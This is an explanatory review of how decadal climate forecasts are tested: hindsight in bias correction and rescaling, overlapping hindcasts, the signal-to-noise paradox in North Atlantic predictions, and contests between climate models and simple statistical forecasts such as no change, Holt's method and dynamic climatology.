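Researchers can measure how much the eruptions help by running the hindcasts with and without them. In *The impact of stratospheric volcanic aerosol on decadal-scale climate predictions*, Timmreck, Pohlmann and colleagues (2016) did this with a German prediction system and found that including eruptions significantly affected the skill for global temperature in the first five years after a strong eruption. In *Impact of volcanic eruptions on CMIP6 decadal predictions*, Bilbao (2024) compared the two sets of hindcasts for several newer models and found that the ones with eruptions were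 better overall.

Including volcanic eruptions does not improve hindcasts everywhere. In *Volcanic forcing degrades multiyear-to-decadal prediction skill in the tropical Pacific* (2023), hindcasts that included eruptions were significantly worse at predicting the central and eastern tropical Pacific than those without them, after detrending. Including an eruption helps a forecast only if the model responds to it correctly. Bilbao's models tended to develop El Niño conditions in the first year and a stronger Atlantic overturning circulation in the following years, but the responses varied with the model and the eruption. Hermanson (2020) found that models can produce a pattern like the North Atlantic Oscillation in the first winter after an eruption, but its effects on surface temperature are weaker than observed.

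For a fair score, a hindcast should leave out only the eruptions that came after its start date. A forecaster in November 1991 knew about Pinatubo and could have included it. The years after an unforeseen eruption should still count towards the score, since future forecasts will face the same risk. A score from hindcasts that are given all the eruptions instead measures whether the model responds properly once someone supplies the forcing. This is also useful, because forecasters can rerun their models after an eruption. Several centres rehearsed this in the *Decadal climate predictions for the Volcanic Response Readiness Exercise (VolRes-RE)*, rerunning their forecasts for 2022–26 as if a large volcano had erupted in April 2022.

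The other forcings matter less over a few years. Like carbon dioxide concentrations, the sun's eleven-year cycle is roughly predictable.

### Corrections from the future

The drift correction subtracts a model's average at each lead time. Researchers usually compute that average from all available hindcasts, so a forecast launched in 1980 benefits from information about how the model behaved in 2000.

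Risbey and colleagues measured how much El Niño forecasts up to 11 months ahead benefit from using averages from the period being tested. They scored forecasts for 1999 to 2016 from nine models, with ten runs each, in two ways. The "unfair" version used the models' own averages from that period, and the "fair" version used their averages from 1982 to 1998. Six months ahead, the unfair version was closer to the observations more often for all but one of the models, and in about 80% of comparisons for the worst-affected group. One model's fair forecasts were about 1 °C too warm on average, twice the anomaly that defines an El Niño.

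The difference arises because a model's error depends on the state of the climate. The central Pacific cooled slightly between the two periods, while most of the models became increasingly too warm. With the fair correction, the models were generally no better than a simple regression on the current temperature, and two models that had been among the best under the unfair method were among the worst. Applying the same unfair correction to every model therefore doesn't make the comparison a reliable guide to real forecasts.

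The WMO's guidelines recommend leave-out testing, which excludes each forecast from the data used to correct it. Risbey and colleagues tried this, removing up to seven years around each forecast, but the results hardly changed. The remaining years still came mostly from the same period, with the same background climate, so they contained nearly the same information about the model's error.

A correction from data available at launch solves the problem. Risbey and colleagues tested a moving window of the previous 17 years and a growing window of all earlier forecasts. Both gave better results than the fixed early period, presumably because recent errors are more like current ones. The drawback is a shortage of data, which is worse for decadal forecasts. To correct the fifth year of a forecast launched in late 1990, a forecaster could have used launches up to about 1985. That gives 26 cases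 with yearly launches since 1960, but only six with the five-year spacing of CMIP5.

The El Niño results don't show how large the effect is several years ahead, though it grew with lead time in the test. For decadal forecasts it is probably largest where a model's trend is wrong, as in the Southern Ocean, because the model's error in 1980 is then a poor guide to its error in 2010.

Some corrections also adjust the model's trend. *Examining reliability of seasonal to decadal sea surface temperature forecasts* (Ho, Hawkins and colleagues, 2013) removed the difference between the modelled and observed trends at every grid point. This suited a study of internal variability, but it gives each forecast the observed warming rate of the whole period, which nobody knew in 1970.

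### Benchmarks and overlapping launches

Hindsight in the benchmark has the opposite effect, because it makes the rival forecast harder to beat. Suppose the climate warms steadily with random yearly fluctuations, and a forecaster fits a straight line to the 30 years before launch and extends it five years. The expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{30} + \frac{19.5^2}{2247.5}\right) \approx 1.20\,\sigma^2$$

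where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the fluctuations, 19.5 is the distance in years from the middle of the 30-year record to the target, and 2247.5 is the sum of squared distances within that record. If the forecaster knew the true line, the error would be $\sigma^2$. Hindsight is worth about a sixth of the squared error here, and a climate model that loses narrowly to a trend line fitted afterwards might have beaten one fitted at the time.

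Overlap is a problem even when all the data are honest. Ho and colleagues had 46 launches, one each November, and each forecast ran for nine years. The eight-year averages from neighbouring launches share seven years. If the years themselves were independent, a standard formula would reduce the 46 cases to

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{46}{1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{7}\left(1-\frac{k}{8}\right)^2} \approx 8.6$$

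or about nine. With 46 independent cases, a correlation of 0.5 would arise by luck about once in 2,500 tests. With nine, it would arise about once in six. The ocean's memory makes neighbouring years more alike, so even nine is generous.

The significance of published results can depend on whether overlapping hindcasts are counted as independent. With only nine independent cases, the 2019 ensemble's correlation of 0.49 with the North Atlantic Oscillation has a $p$ of about 0.09 even in a one-sided test, instead of the published 0.02. It is safer to resample in blocks at least as long as the overlap. Extra launches still help average out noise, but they add little new information about the real climate. When Ho and colleagues kept only one launch in five, their maps of ensemble spread looked much the same.

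### When a model predicts reality better than itself

Some differences between a hindcast and a forecast work against the hindcast. Early ocean measurements were sparse, and a more surprising handicap comes from the models themselves.

Each run of an ensemble contains a part that all the runs share, the signal, and a part that is its own, the noise. Averaging the runs keeps the signal and cancels most of the noise. Researchers compare the real climate with the model's by means of the ratio of predictable components:

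$$\mathrm{RPC} = \frac{\text{correlation of the ensemble mean with reality}}{\text{correlation of the ensemble mean with a single run}}$$

The ratio compares how well the model predicts the real climate with how well it predicts its own runs. If the model were a faithful copy of the climate, reality would behave like one more run and the ratio would be 1. If the model had the wrong physics, we would expect it to predict its own runs better than reality, giving a ratio below 1. A ratio above 1 means the model predicts reality better than it predicts its own runs.

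In an invented example, a pressure index fluctuates with a standard deviation of 1 in reality and in every run. The model's signal has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the mean of a very large ensemble has a correlation of 0.2 with any one run and explains 4% of its variance. But the same ensemble mean has a correlation of 0.6 with reality and explains 36% of its variance. The ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3. This is a paradox because the runs share the model's equations and reality doesn't, so the ensemble should predict a run better than it predicts reality. The usual interpretation is that the model gets the timing of the signal right but makes the signal at least three times too small.

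This weak signal can make a hindcast score understate a model's skill in two ways. First, a small ensemble can't separate the signal from the noise. In the invented case, an average of ten runs has a correlation of only 0.33 with reality, and it takes 100 runs to reach 0.54. Second, squared error penalises forecasts whose swings are too small. Even a very large ensemble has a mean square skill score of $0.6^2 - (0.6-0.2)^2 = 0.20$, whereas swings of the right size would give 0.36. Smith, Eade and colleagues (2018), in *How skilful are decadal predictions?*, therefore argued for judging such forecasts by correlation, and warned that probabilities taken directly from the runs also understate the skill.

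### The North Atlantic results

Forecasts of the winter circulation over the North Atlantic gave the first evidence of the paradox in 2014, and Adam Scaife and Doug Smith of the Met Office reviewed the later work in 2018. That year, Smith's team reported a ratio above 6 for the North Atlantic Oscillation, from 71 runs of decadal hindcasts averaged over years 2 to 9.

Smith, Scaife and colleagues (2020), in *North Atlantic climate far more predictable than models imply*, then pooled a much larger set and looked at winters. A talk on the same work, *Gross underestimation of decadal atmospheric circulation signals in climate models* (2020), reports 14 models from CMIP5 and CMIP6, 169 runs per launch and more than 77,000 simulated years. The ensemble mean had a correlation of 0.79 with the observed oscillation in years 2 to 9, so it could explain 62% of the variance. The ratio was 11. Smith and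 colleagues concluded that the models' signal is about ten times too small, and that extracting it takes about 100 times as many runs as a perfect model would need. The factor of 100 is ten squared, because averaging $N$ runs divides the noise variance by $N$.

The signal is so weak that the formula for the ratio matters. Roberts (2026), in *Estimating ensemble-mean anomaly correlations and the ratio of predictable components*, compares four formulas in a technical note from the European weather centre. The original one, from 2014, divides the correlation with reality by the ratio of two standard deviations, that of the ensemble mean and that of the individual runs. But the mean of a limited number of runs still contains noise, which reduces the correlation and inflates the standard deviation, so the formula gives too low a ratio. A later version from 2022 corrects only the second error.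 Roberts's formula removes the noise from both parts by estimating the signal's variance as

$$\text{signal variance} = \text{variance of the ensemble mean} - \frac{\text{noise variance}}{N}$$

Applied to the invented case, where the true ratio is 3, the formulas give these results on average, provided there are many past forecasts:

| Formula | 10 runs | 100 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviations (2014) | 0.9 | 2.4 |
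| Partly corrected (2022) | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Two correlations (2018) | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Roberts | 3.0 | 3.0 |

A researcher with ten runs and the original formula would have found no paradox at all.

Smith and colleagues' talk uses the original formula. A correlation of 0.79 and a ratio of 11 imply that the ensemble mean varies about 7% as much as a single run. But the average of 169 runs of pure noise would vary about 8% as much ($1/\sqrt{169}$). The figures fit better with a second average in the talk, which contains 676 runs and probably pools four neighbouring launches, because pure noise would then give about 4%. For 676 runs, Roberts's formula raises the ratio to about 15 and the correlation to about 0.93. The signal would then be even weaker than Smith and colleagues estimated, and close to the limit of what that many runs can detect. Roberts notes that near this limit the estimated variance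 of the signal can be negative or the estimated correlation above 1, and recommends reporting these impossible values because they show that the data can't resolve the signal.

### Possible causes

Weisheimer, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *The Signal-to-Noise Paradox in Climate Forecasts*, summarise a workshop on the problem, and their co-authors include Scaife and Smith. They expect several faults to contribute:

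- **Weak links between distant regions.** Changes in the tropics affect the North Atlantic less in the models than in reality. One example is the quasi-biennial oscillation, a reversal of the winds high above the equator about every 14 months. When researchers artificially strengthened its link to the North Atlantic in a set of seasonal forecasts, the paradox disappeared.
- **Weak feedback from storms.** Storms help to maintain the jet stream, and over the North Atlantic this effect is too weak in almost all current models. It strengthens on finer grids, and Smith and colleagues suggested that cells of 10 kilometres or less may be necessary.
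- **Blurred weather regimes.** Strommen and Palmer (2019), in *Signal and noise in regime systems*, start from the idea that the atmosphere prefers a few persistent patterns. If a model's patterns are too indistinct and it leaves them too easily, its runs will be noisier than reality even when it correctly predicts which pattern is likelier.
- **Poor exchange between ocean and air**, especially around strong currents such as the Gulf Stream.

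The fine-grid NCAR hindcasts improved both the skill and the signal-to-noise ratio, which supports the idea that resolution matters. But Weisheimer and colleagues point out that it is unclear which aspect of the finer grid was responsible.

### Is the paradox real?

With so few independent cases, a faithful model can appear paradoxical by chance. If the model in the invented example is right and its true correlation with reality is 0.2, nine independent cases would still give a measured correlation of 0.6 or more about 11% of the time, and so a ratio of 3 or higher.

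Luck is a less satisfying explanation for the decadal results. If reality were as unpredictable as it is in the model runs, the true correlation would be about 0.07, and a correlation as high as 0.79 would occur in less than 1% of samples with nine cases, or about 4% with six. In 2016 another group tested seasonal forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation with a simple statistical model and also found the weak signal significant. But these calculations assume that researchers chose the region and the period without looking at the results.

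Weisheimer and colleagues give several reasons for doubt. In seasonal hindcasts covering 110 years, parts of the North Atlantic had ratios above 1 towards the end of the twentieth century but not in the middle decades, and they found no period in which the ratio for the winter oscillation was robustly above 1. A few extreme winters account for most of the effect. Workshop participants also agreed that multi-model ensembles, like the one that produced the ratio of 11, cannot reliably diagnose the paradox. If 14 models respond differently to the same conditions, their responses partly cancel, so the average signal is weak even if each model's signal has a realistic strength.

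Another doubt concerns how researchers assemble the hindcasts. In *A perfect-model perspective on the signal-to-noise paradox*, Donat, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) had a model predict its own earlier simulation. They launched ten runs every year from 1960 to 2014, each eleven years long (Tourigny, 2026, *Understanding inter-annual to decadal predictability in the EC-Earth3 model*). The ensemble predicted the earlier simulation better than it predicted its own runs, so the paradox appeared even though there were no errors in the equations, no drift and no jolt at the start.

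Donat and colleagues attribute the result to the way researchers join separate launches into one series. The earlier simulation is continuous, like the real climate, so its eight-year averages change smoothly between launch dates. Runs launched in 1970 and 1971 have unrelated weather, so a series made from such runs jumps from one launch date to the next. Tourigny shows that the ratio was larger where this mismatch was larger.

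The mismatch probably matters because a smooth series contains few independent values, so it can easily match the ensemble mean by luck. The comparison also used only places where the forecasts had significant positive skill, which would favour places where the match was lucky. Part of the paradox in real hindcasts may arise in the same way. But Tourigny's results are for temperature and pressure at single grid points, so they don't show that the effect could produce a ratio of 11 for the North Atlantic Oscillation.

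Yashas, Saha and colleagues (2026) question the statistics in *Why does the signal-to-noise paradox exist in seasonal climate predictability?*, a study of summer forecasts for the tropics and subtropics with 52 runs a year over 41 years. They found that the size of the noise was correlated with the signal, though the usual calculation assumes the two are unrelated. The supposed upper limit on skill was also a poor guide to the actual skill. This weakens the case for treating perfect-model experiments as a limit on what forecasters can achieve.

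Current models probably underestimate the predictable part of the North Atlantic winter, since they have known faults that would cause this. The factor of ten is much less certain.

### Why rescaling brings back hindsight

If the signal has the right timing but is too small, a forecaster can enlarge it. Smith and colleagues scaled up the ensemble mean of the oscillation until its variance matched the estimated predictable variance in the observations. They then kept only the 20 runs whose oscillation was closest to the scaled forecast, and used those runs to predict temperature and rainfall. The method greatly improved hindcasts of winter climate in Europe and eastern North America, and also improved those of Atlantic multidecadal variability.

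But the scaling factor comes from the same observations the forecast is supposed to predict. It depends on the correlation between forecast and outcome, and an estimate of 0.79 from nine independent cases has a 95% range of roughly 0.25 to 0.95. The true factor could therefore be a third of the estimate. Leaving out the year being forecast helps little if the other years contain the same long rise of the oscillation from the 1960s to about 1990. A forecaster in late 1985 would have had only 17 completed forecasts for years 2 to 9, covering three separate eight-year periods, and couldn't have known that the rise would continue.

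Rescaling also increases both the possible gain and the possible loss in skill. In the invented case, the enlarged forecast has a standard deviation of 0.6. If the correlation stays at 0.6, the skill score rises from 0.20 to 0.36. If the correlation falls to zero in future, the enlarged forecast scores −0.36, compared with −0.04 for the original. A fair test would set the scaling factor using only earlier launches, or publish the rescaled forecast and wait for the observations.

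Some researchers now apply the same reasoning to longer periods. *Mitigation needed to avoid unprecedented multi-decadal North Atlantic Oscillation magnitude* (2025) accounts for the paradox in projections under high emissions and finds a much larger future rise in the oscillation. This adjustment is justified only if the models' weak signal is a real fault that will persist under stronger greenhouse forcing.

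### Do the runs spread out by the right amount?

An ensemble can have a good average and still give bad probabilities. Ho and colleagues tested the spread of Met Office hindcasts of sea surface temperature, with nine runs per launch. They compared the spread with the forecast errors and allowed for the noise that remains in an average of only nine runs. For $m$ runs, the variance around their mean should be

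$$\sigma_e^2 = \frac{m}{m+1}\,\mathrm{MSE}$$

where MSE is the mean square error of the ensemble mean.

Ensembles started from observations tended to be overconfident at lead times under two years, especially in the tropics. In the first winter, runs that differed only in their starting states were too close together almost everywhere, which made the forecasts overconfident. Varying the model's uncertain parameters widened the spread and helped somewhat. Runs not started from observations were generally too far apart in the same season, so Ho and colleagues attributed the narrow spread to initialisation.

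At longer lead times the error reversed. By year nine, the spread was significantly too wide at 65 to 75% of grid points and too narrow at only 1 to 2%, all in the tropical Pacific. In the North Atlantic it was up to twice as wide as it should have been. With the model's own simulations in place of observations, the spread was about right in most places. The excess therefore came from the model's internal variability, which was at least double the observed variability in parts of the North Atlantic and North Pacific.

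This differs from the signal-to-noise problem in the North Atlantic Oscillation, where, according to Smith and colleagues, the total variability is about right but too little of it is predictable. In both cases, though, the forecast is less confident than it could be. Suppose a patch of sea has to be 0.2 °C warmer than the forecast average to cross a threshold. If the true standard deviation is 0.2 °C, the chance is 16%. An ensemble with twice the spread gives 31%.

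Ho and colleagues removed errors in the long-term trend, so their results describe the fluctuations around it. They cite an earlier study of 54 runs from the European weather centre in which the probabilities for large regions were well calibrated overall, but much less so after the researchers removed the trends. Both results come from systems more than a decade old, and newer models may behave differently. Still, the results suggest that a single adjustment cannot fix an ensemble at every lead time, since widening the spread to correct overconfidence in the first winter may worsen the forecast for year five.

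## Climate models against simpler forecasting methods

Some of the forecasting methods that are hardest for climate models to beat run in seconds on an ordinary computer. In 2007, forecasting researchers, who mostly study sales, energy use and the economy, began to insist that climate models be compared with such methods. Some of them doubted that the models could beat even the simplest forecast, that the temperature will not change.

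### The case for assuming no change

In *Global Warming* (2007), Green and Armstrong audited the chapter of the IPCC's 2007 report that evaluates climate models. They compared it with 140 principles that Armstrong and others had drawn from decades of contests between forecasting methods. They judged 127 of the principles relevant, found enough information to rate the chapter on 89, and concluded that it violated 72.

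The audit is weak evidence about accuracy because it rates procedures, not forecasts. Both raters had helped develop the audit software, each spent about an hour on the ratings, and nobody else had accepted their invitation to repeat the exercise. Some of the violations are ordinary practice in many sciences, including testing for statistical significance and comparing methods by root mean square error.

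Green and Armstrong's complaint about the missing track record was much better. The IPCC chapter gave no errors for long-range forecasts of years whose data had not been used to build the models. Green and Armstrong proposed withholding the later part of the record, forecasting it 1 to 20 years ahead, and comparing the errors with those of a no-change forecast. If a model did worse than the no-change forecast at 20 years, there would be no reason to trust it at 100. The Met Office published its first decadal hindcasts only that year, so the criticism was largely fair.

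Green and Armstrong chose no change as the benchmark because they thought climate was extremely uncertain and any predicted change could be wrong. But their own principles also allow a forecaster to follow a long-term trend if it is firmly established and there is no firm reason to expect it to change. The disagreement was therefore about whether the warming was established. Green and Armstrong doubted even the current trend, and quoted a claim that surface temperatures had stood still since 1998. If the world is warming by 0.02 °C a year, a no-change forecast is on average 0.2 °C too cold after ten years, which is twice the typical scatter of single years.

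Gavin Schmidt replied within weeks. *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast* (2007) took them to be arguing that the projections must be wrong because they were not "scientific forecasts". This reading is a little harsh on parts of their paper, where they accept that long-term climate forecasting may be possible but say nobody has demonstrated it. In the abstract, though, they give a forecast of warming no more credence than one of cooling.

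*Validity of climate change forecasting for public policy decision making* (Green, Armstrong and Soon, 2009) reported that the errors of the projections were more than seven times those of a no-change forecast. The test was unfair because it applied a warming rate that belongs to rapidly rising carbon dioxide to periods when carbon dioxide was rising far more slowly. As Green, Soon and Armstrong (2013) explain in *Evidence-Based Forecasting for Climate Change*, an unpublished manuscript, the IPCC had not published the forecasts tested. Green and colleagues produced them by assuming 0.03 °C of warming a year. Their forecasts reached 100 years ahead in a record that begins in 1850, so the longest ones must start before about 1910. At one to ten years ahead, the errors of the assumed rate were 45% larger than those of no change.

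### A bet that Al Gore declined

In June 2007 Armstrong, a marketing professor at the Wharton School, challenged former US vice-president Al Gore to a bet on global temperature over the next ten years, with Armstrong forecasting no change. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *An inconvenient bet* (2007) reported that each would put $10,000 in escrow and that the winner would choose a charity. Armstrong told Econlib (2007), an economics website, that the bet concerned the size of the forecast errors, not the direction of temperature change. Gore declined, but Armstrong tracked the results anyway.

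The rules of Armstrong's contest changed over time. HotWhopper (2018), a blog that criticises climate sceptics, quotes a first version based on ten weather stations, in which Armstrong would update his no-change forecast every January using the latest year's temperatures. A reader of the blog noted that these updates would have built the warming into the no-change forecast, and that temperatures at a single station vary so much that the result would have been close to random. By 2016 Armstrong was using a satellite record of the lower atmosphere. The no-change forecast stayed at the 2007 average, the other forecast rose from that average by 0.3 °C per decade, and each forecast's score was the sum of its monthly errors.

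Green and colleagues reported that the no-change forecast was ahead after five years, with a smaller error than the warming forecast in 40 of the 60 months and a total error 14% lower. Armstrong then claimed a win for the full period from 2008 to 2017 in Fox News' *Al Gore would have lost global warming bet, academic says*, although the warming forecast had been more accurate in the last two years.

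HotWhopper calculated that the satellite record warmed at 0.45 °C per decade over the same ten years, faster than the forecast that supposedly lost. Both results can be true because the score depends on how many months the temperature was closer to each forecast, and by how much, rather than on the trend. The warming forecast is closer whenever the temperature is above a line midway between the two forecasts, which starts at the 2007 average and rises by 0.015 °C a year. Temperatures were mostly below that line in the first years of the bet and well above it in the last ones. The low start made the trend steeper but counted against the warming forecast. Another reader of HotWhopper calculated that starting the warming forecast about 0.04 °C lower would have reversed the result.

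So Armstrong would narrowly have won under the rules he settled on, but would have lost clearly if the bet had been about the trend or the final temperature. He had put his own chance of winning at somewhat less than 70%, according to Wharton Magazine's *A friendly bet on global warming*, so even he expected natural variation to affect the result substantially. By the end of 2020 he had nearly lost his lead in the monthly score, and he was already behind in a version based on yearly values, according to Schmidt's *Don’t climate bet against the house* (2021). Schmidt also pointed out that the IPCC's 2007 forecast was closer to 0.2 °C per decade than to 0.3.

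Dana Nuccitelli and Rob Honeycutt bet the blogger Pierre Gosselin and his readers that 2011–2020 would be warmer than 2001–2010, and it was. This simpler bet gave a clearer result than Armstrong's contest because averaging over a decade removes most of the noise that decided the contest. A forecast of no change from one decade to the next has done badly since the 1970s.

### The contest between the Met Office model and seven statistical methods

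Fildes and Kourentzes ran a test close to the one Green and Armstrong had asked for. They took the Met Office's global temperature series from 1850 and used seven methods to forecast up to 20 years ahead from the end of each year from 1938 to 2006. For each starting year, they re-estimated every method using only data up to that year.

The methods ranged from no change to small neural networks. Holt's method, the one that did best against the climate model, keeps a running estimate of the current level $\ell$ and the current yearly rise $b$, and updates both when a new temperature $y$ arrives:

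$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1}), \qquad b_t = \beta(\ell_t-\ell_{t-1}) + (1-\beta)\,b_{t-1}$$

The forecast for $h$ years ahead is $\ell_t + h\,b_t$, where $\ell_t$ is the current level and $b_t$ is the yearly rise. The past data determine the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ used to update them. Suppose, for illustration, that the level is 0.40 °C, the rise is 0.02 °C a year, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The method then forecasts 0.42 °C for next year. If the measured temperature is 0.50 °C instead, the level becomes 0.46 °C, the rise becomes 0.028 °C a year, and the new ten-year forecast is 0.74 °C. It would have been 0.62 °C if the measurement had matched the forecast, so a difference of 0.08 °C in one year's temperature changes the ten-year forecast by 0.12 °C. This response is useful when a new trend is beginning but harmful when an El Niño caused the difference.

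The other methods were a smoothed level with no trend, a damped trend, which weakens further into the future, an autoregression that predicts each yearly change from earlier ones, and two neural networks. One used only past temperatures. The other also used carbon dioxide emissions, with future emissions taken from a statistical forecast so that it had no information from the future. Fildes and Kourentzes also averaged the forecasts from all seven methods.

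The climate model was the Met Office's 2007 system, run four times from each launch date. It used the actual greenhouse gas concentrations but included volcanic eruptions only after they had happened. Fildes and Kourentzes scored its raw forecasts. The Met Office normally averages forecasts from several successive launches, which would have reduced the model's errors, especially in the first years.

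These are the mean absolute errors in °C. The years are those being forecast:

| Method | 1–4 years ahead, 1983–2005 | 10 years ahead, 1992–2007 | 10 years ahead, 1948–2007 | 20 years ahead, 1978–2007 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 0.116 | 0.202 | 0.152 | 0.273 |
| Smoothed level | 0.106 | 0.220 | 0.156 | 0.290 |
| Holt's trend | 0.084 | 0.088 | 0.184 | 0.306 |
| Damped trend | 0.098 | 0.195 | 0.158 | 0.287 |
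| Autoregression | 0.113 | 0.169 | 0.140 | 0.220 |
| Network, temperature only | 0.094 | 0.098 | 0.136 | 0.175 |
| Network with CO2 emissions | 0.098 | 0.088 | 0.154 | 0.131 |
| Average of the seven | 0.092 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.212 |
| Met Office model | 0.067 | 0.127 | – | – |
| Number of cases | 20 | 16 | 60 | 30 |

The Met Office model had the smallest error one to four years ahead, a fifth smaller than that of Holt's method. Ten years ahead, its error was larger than those of Holt's method and both networks, but still well below that of a forecast of no change.

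Holt's method beat the climate model, but its earlier record was poor. The published averages imply that its ten-year forecasts for the 44 target years from 1948 to 1991 had a mean error of about 0.22 °C, the worst of all the methods, against 0.13 °C for no change. A forecaster who chose a method by its track record in the 1980s would probably have taken the autoregression, no change or the average of all seven, and none of these did better than the climate model in the 16 cases that followed. Fildes and Kourentzes acknowledge that comparing many statistical methods with one climate model risks favouring the statistical side.

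The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the model's errors. A later comparison gives each error as a fraction of the no-change error, with the Met Office model at 0.78 for one to four years and 0.86 for ten. The table above implies 0.58 and 0.63 for the model, but its figures for the statistical methods match the later fractions. If the larger fractions are right, the model is less accurate than Holt's method at both ranges, and clearly less accurate than the average of all seven at ten years.

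Fildes and Kourentzes then asked whether the statistical methods contained anything that the climate model lacked. They fitted the model's ten-year errors to each rival's forecasts:

$$T - M = a_0 + a_1 S + e$$

Here $T$ is the observed temperature, $M$ the Met Office forecast, $S$ the statistical forecast and $e$ the residual. If $a_1$ differs from zero, the statistical forecast adds information. Holt's method did so, with $a_1$ at 0.56 ($p = 0.014$), and the standard error fell from 0.103 °C to 0.084 °C, or 18%. They concluded that the model had not captured the local trend properly and that it reacted too strongly to conditions at the start of the forecast.

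That conclusion rests on a fit to 16 overlapping forecasts, not on a test against new data. Of the eight statistical forecasts tried, only Holt's was significant. With eight independent tries, at least one $p$ of 0.014 or lower would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The similarity between the forecasts lowers that probability, but the overlap between the ten-year periods raises it.

### Single places

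The same paper tested an average of several climate projections at six places, including Athens, Khartoum and Manaus. The average's errors were 3.7 times those of a forecast of no change one year ahead, and 2.7 times ten years ahead.

Errors that large probably come mostly from constant offsets. A climate model's grid cell may be two degrees too warm for a particular weather station every year, and subtracting the offset, as decadal forecasters do, would remove that part of the error. Keenlyside wrote in a published commentary that modellers had not designed such projections to follow a region's ups and downs over a decade. Fildes and Kourentzes said that these simulations are not forecasts in the same sense as the Met Office's, although people often use them that way.

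The statistical methods did not do well on local temperatures either. Compared with a no-change forecast, the best of them reduced the error by 13% one year ahead and by 10% ten years ahead. For global temperature ten years ahead, Holt's method reduced it by more than half. Swings in local temperature hide the trend that makes global temperature easy to forecast.

### The reply from the no-change side

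Green and colleagues replied in a 2013 manuscript that the no-change forecast was more accurate after all. They added up the 176 errors that Fildes and Kourentzes reported for one to four, ten and twenty years ahead over the longest test periods, and found that the no-change total was 5% smaller than the average total of the six other methods. When they used all 1,190 forecasts from each method, the difference was 2%. For forecasts 11 to 20 years ahead, the six methods were nearly 8% less accurate than the no-change forecast.

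The arithmetic is right, but the average error over methods is an odd comparison, because nobody issues a forecast by picking a method at random. Holt's method accounts for the whole 5%. Without it, the other five methods have an average total error about 1% smaller than that of the no-change forecast. Averaging the forecasts themselves, which a forecaster could do, gives errors 8% smaller than no change, as Green and colleagues report further on.

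The choice of test period affects these comparisons more than the choice of method. Global temperature rose quickly until 1940, stayed level until about 1970 and has risen since. Forecasting no change worked well during the level period, all of which falls within the long test periods. But for 20-year forecasts of temperatures in 1978 to 2007, the no-change forecast had twice the error of the network with carbon dioxide emissions. No change would be the better forecast for the next decade if it resembled 1945–1970, but there is no physical reason to expect that while greenhouse gas concentrations are rising.

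### Their forecasts for 2017 and 2027

Fildes and Kourentzes also published forecasts from the end of 2007, which allow a small test on years nobody had seen. The forecasts are departures from the 1961–1990 average in HadCRUT3, the Met Office dataset of the time, in which 2007 was 0.40 °C above that average.

The Met Office has since replaced that dataset, so the safest comparison is between changes since 2007. HotWhopper gives a rise of 0.28 °C from 2008 to 2017 in the Met Office series. The year 2008 was cool because of La Niña, about 0.1 °C below 2007, so the rise from 2007 was about 0.18 °C. The errors below use that figure:

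| Method | Forecast for 2017 (°C) | Error in the change since 2007 (°C) | Forecast for 2027 (°C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 0.40 | −0.18 | 0.40 |
| Holt's trend | 0.70 | +0.12 | 0.91 |
| Damped trend | 0.62 | +0.04 | 0.71 |
| Autoregression | 0.45 | −0.13 | 0.51 |
| Network, temperature only | 0.36 | −0.22 | 0.05 |
| Network with CO2 emissions | 0.56 | −0.02 | 0.75 |
| Average of the seven | 0.50 | −0.08 | 0.54 |

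The network that used carbon dioxide emissions was almost exactly right. The projected rate of 0.18 °C per decade, which Fildes and Kourentzes quote from the IPCC's 2007 report for a high-emission scenario, was also almost exactly right. The network that used only temperatures gave the worst forecast, with slight cooling by 2017 and strong cooling by 2027, even though it had the smallest ten-year error of any method for 1968–2007.

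The ranking depends on the dataset. HadCRUT4, the successor to HadCRUT3, puts 2017 at about 0.68 °C, very close to Holt's forecast of 0.70 °C. But HadCRUT4 also puts 2007 nearly 0.1 °C higher than HadCRUT3 did, so the close match is at least partly due to the change in dataset. The result for this single year is evidence against the no-change forecast and the temperature-only network, but it hardly separates Holt's method from the others that forecast warming.

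The 2027 forecasts can be tested against next year's temperature. The year 2007 was a little under 1 °C above the 1850–1900 average, so the WMO's range of 1.3 °C to 1.9 °C corresponds to a rise since 2007 of very roughly 0.35 to 0.95 °C. Holt's method forecast a rise of 0.52 °C, well inside that range. The network with emissions forecast 0.35 °C, at the bottom edge, and all the other forecasts are below the range.

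### Dynamic climatology

Suckling and Smith compared probabilities rather than single values. They scored the four ENSEMBLES models on nine launches. Their strongest simple opponent was dynamic climatology. A forecaster who wants a range for the temperature $l$ years ahead would do the following:

1. Take the yearly global temperatures since a fixed start date and list every change over $l$ years. Their record gave 48 changes for one year ahead and 40 for nine years ahead.
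2. Add each change to the temperature at launch. With $S_t$ for that temperature and $\Delta_i$ for the changes, the possible outcomes are $e_i = S_t + \Delta_i$.
3. Replace each outcome with a narrow bell curve and average the curves, which turns the list into a smooth set of probabilities.

Suppose the record is 0.10, 0.25, 0.15, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.30 °C. The two-year changes are 0.05, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.00 °C. Adding each change to the latest temperature gives 0.35, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.30 °C as the possible temperatures two years from now. The average of the changes reflects the warming trend, and their spread reflects past El Niños and eruptions, roughly in proportion to how often they occurred. The method uses no physics and no information about the state of the ocean.

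Suckling and Smith also applied the third step, smoothing, to the climate models' runs. The smoothing has two settings, a constant shift and the width of the bell curves. They chose both to minimise the ignorance score, leaving out the launch being tested.

Dynamic climatology beat a fixed climatology by about one bit at every lead time, so it put about twice the probability on the actual temperature. It also beat persistence for about the first six years. For global temperature, none of the four climate models was significantly better than dynamic climatology at any lead time. All four scored systematically worse, and the weakest, the German ECHAM5, trailed by several bits, although the margins of error often included zero. The result was the same under two other scoring rules and in most land regions.

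When Suckling and Smith gave dynamic climatology only the temperatures from before each forecast's launch, it did about as well as it did with later temperatures included, and sometimes slightly better, so hindsight does not explain the result. Extending a straight line fitted to the earlier years did worse.

The small number of launches probably explains part of the models' deficit. With nine launches, and one or two left out for the test, each model's shift and width had to be estimated from about seven past cases. If a model were perfect except for an unknown constant error, a forecaster who estimated that error and the right width of a single bell curve from seven cases would score about half a bit worse, on average, than one who knew both. Dynamic climatology needs little correction, so it loses less. Half a bit is too little to explain a deficit of several bits, but it could explain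 a good part of the smaller ones.

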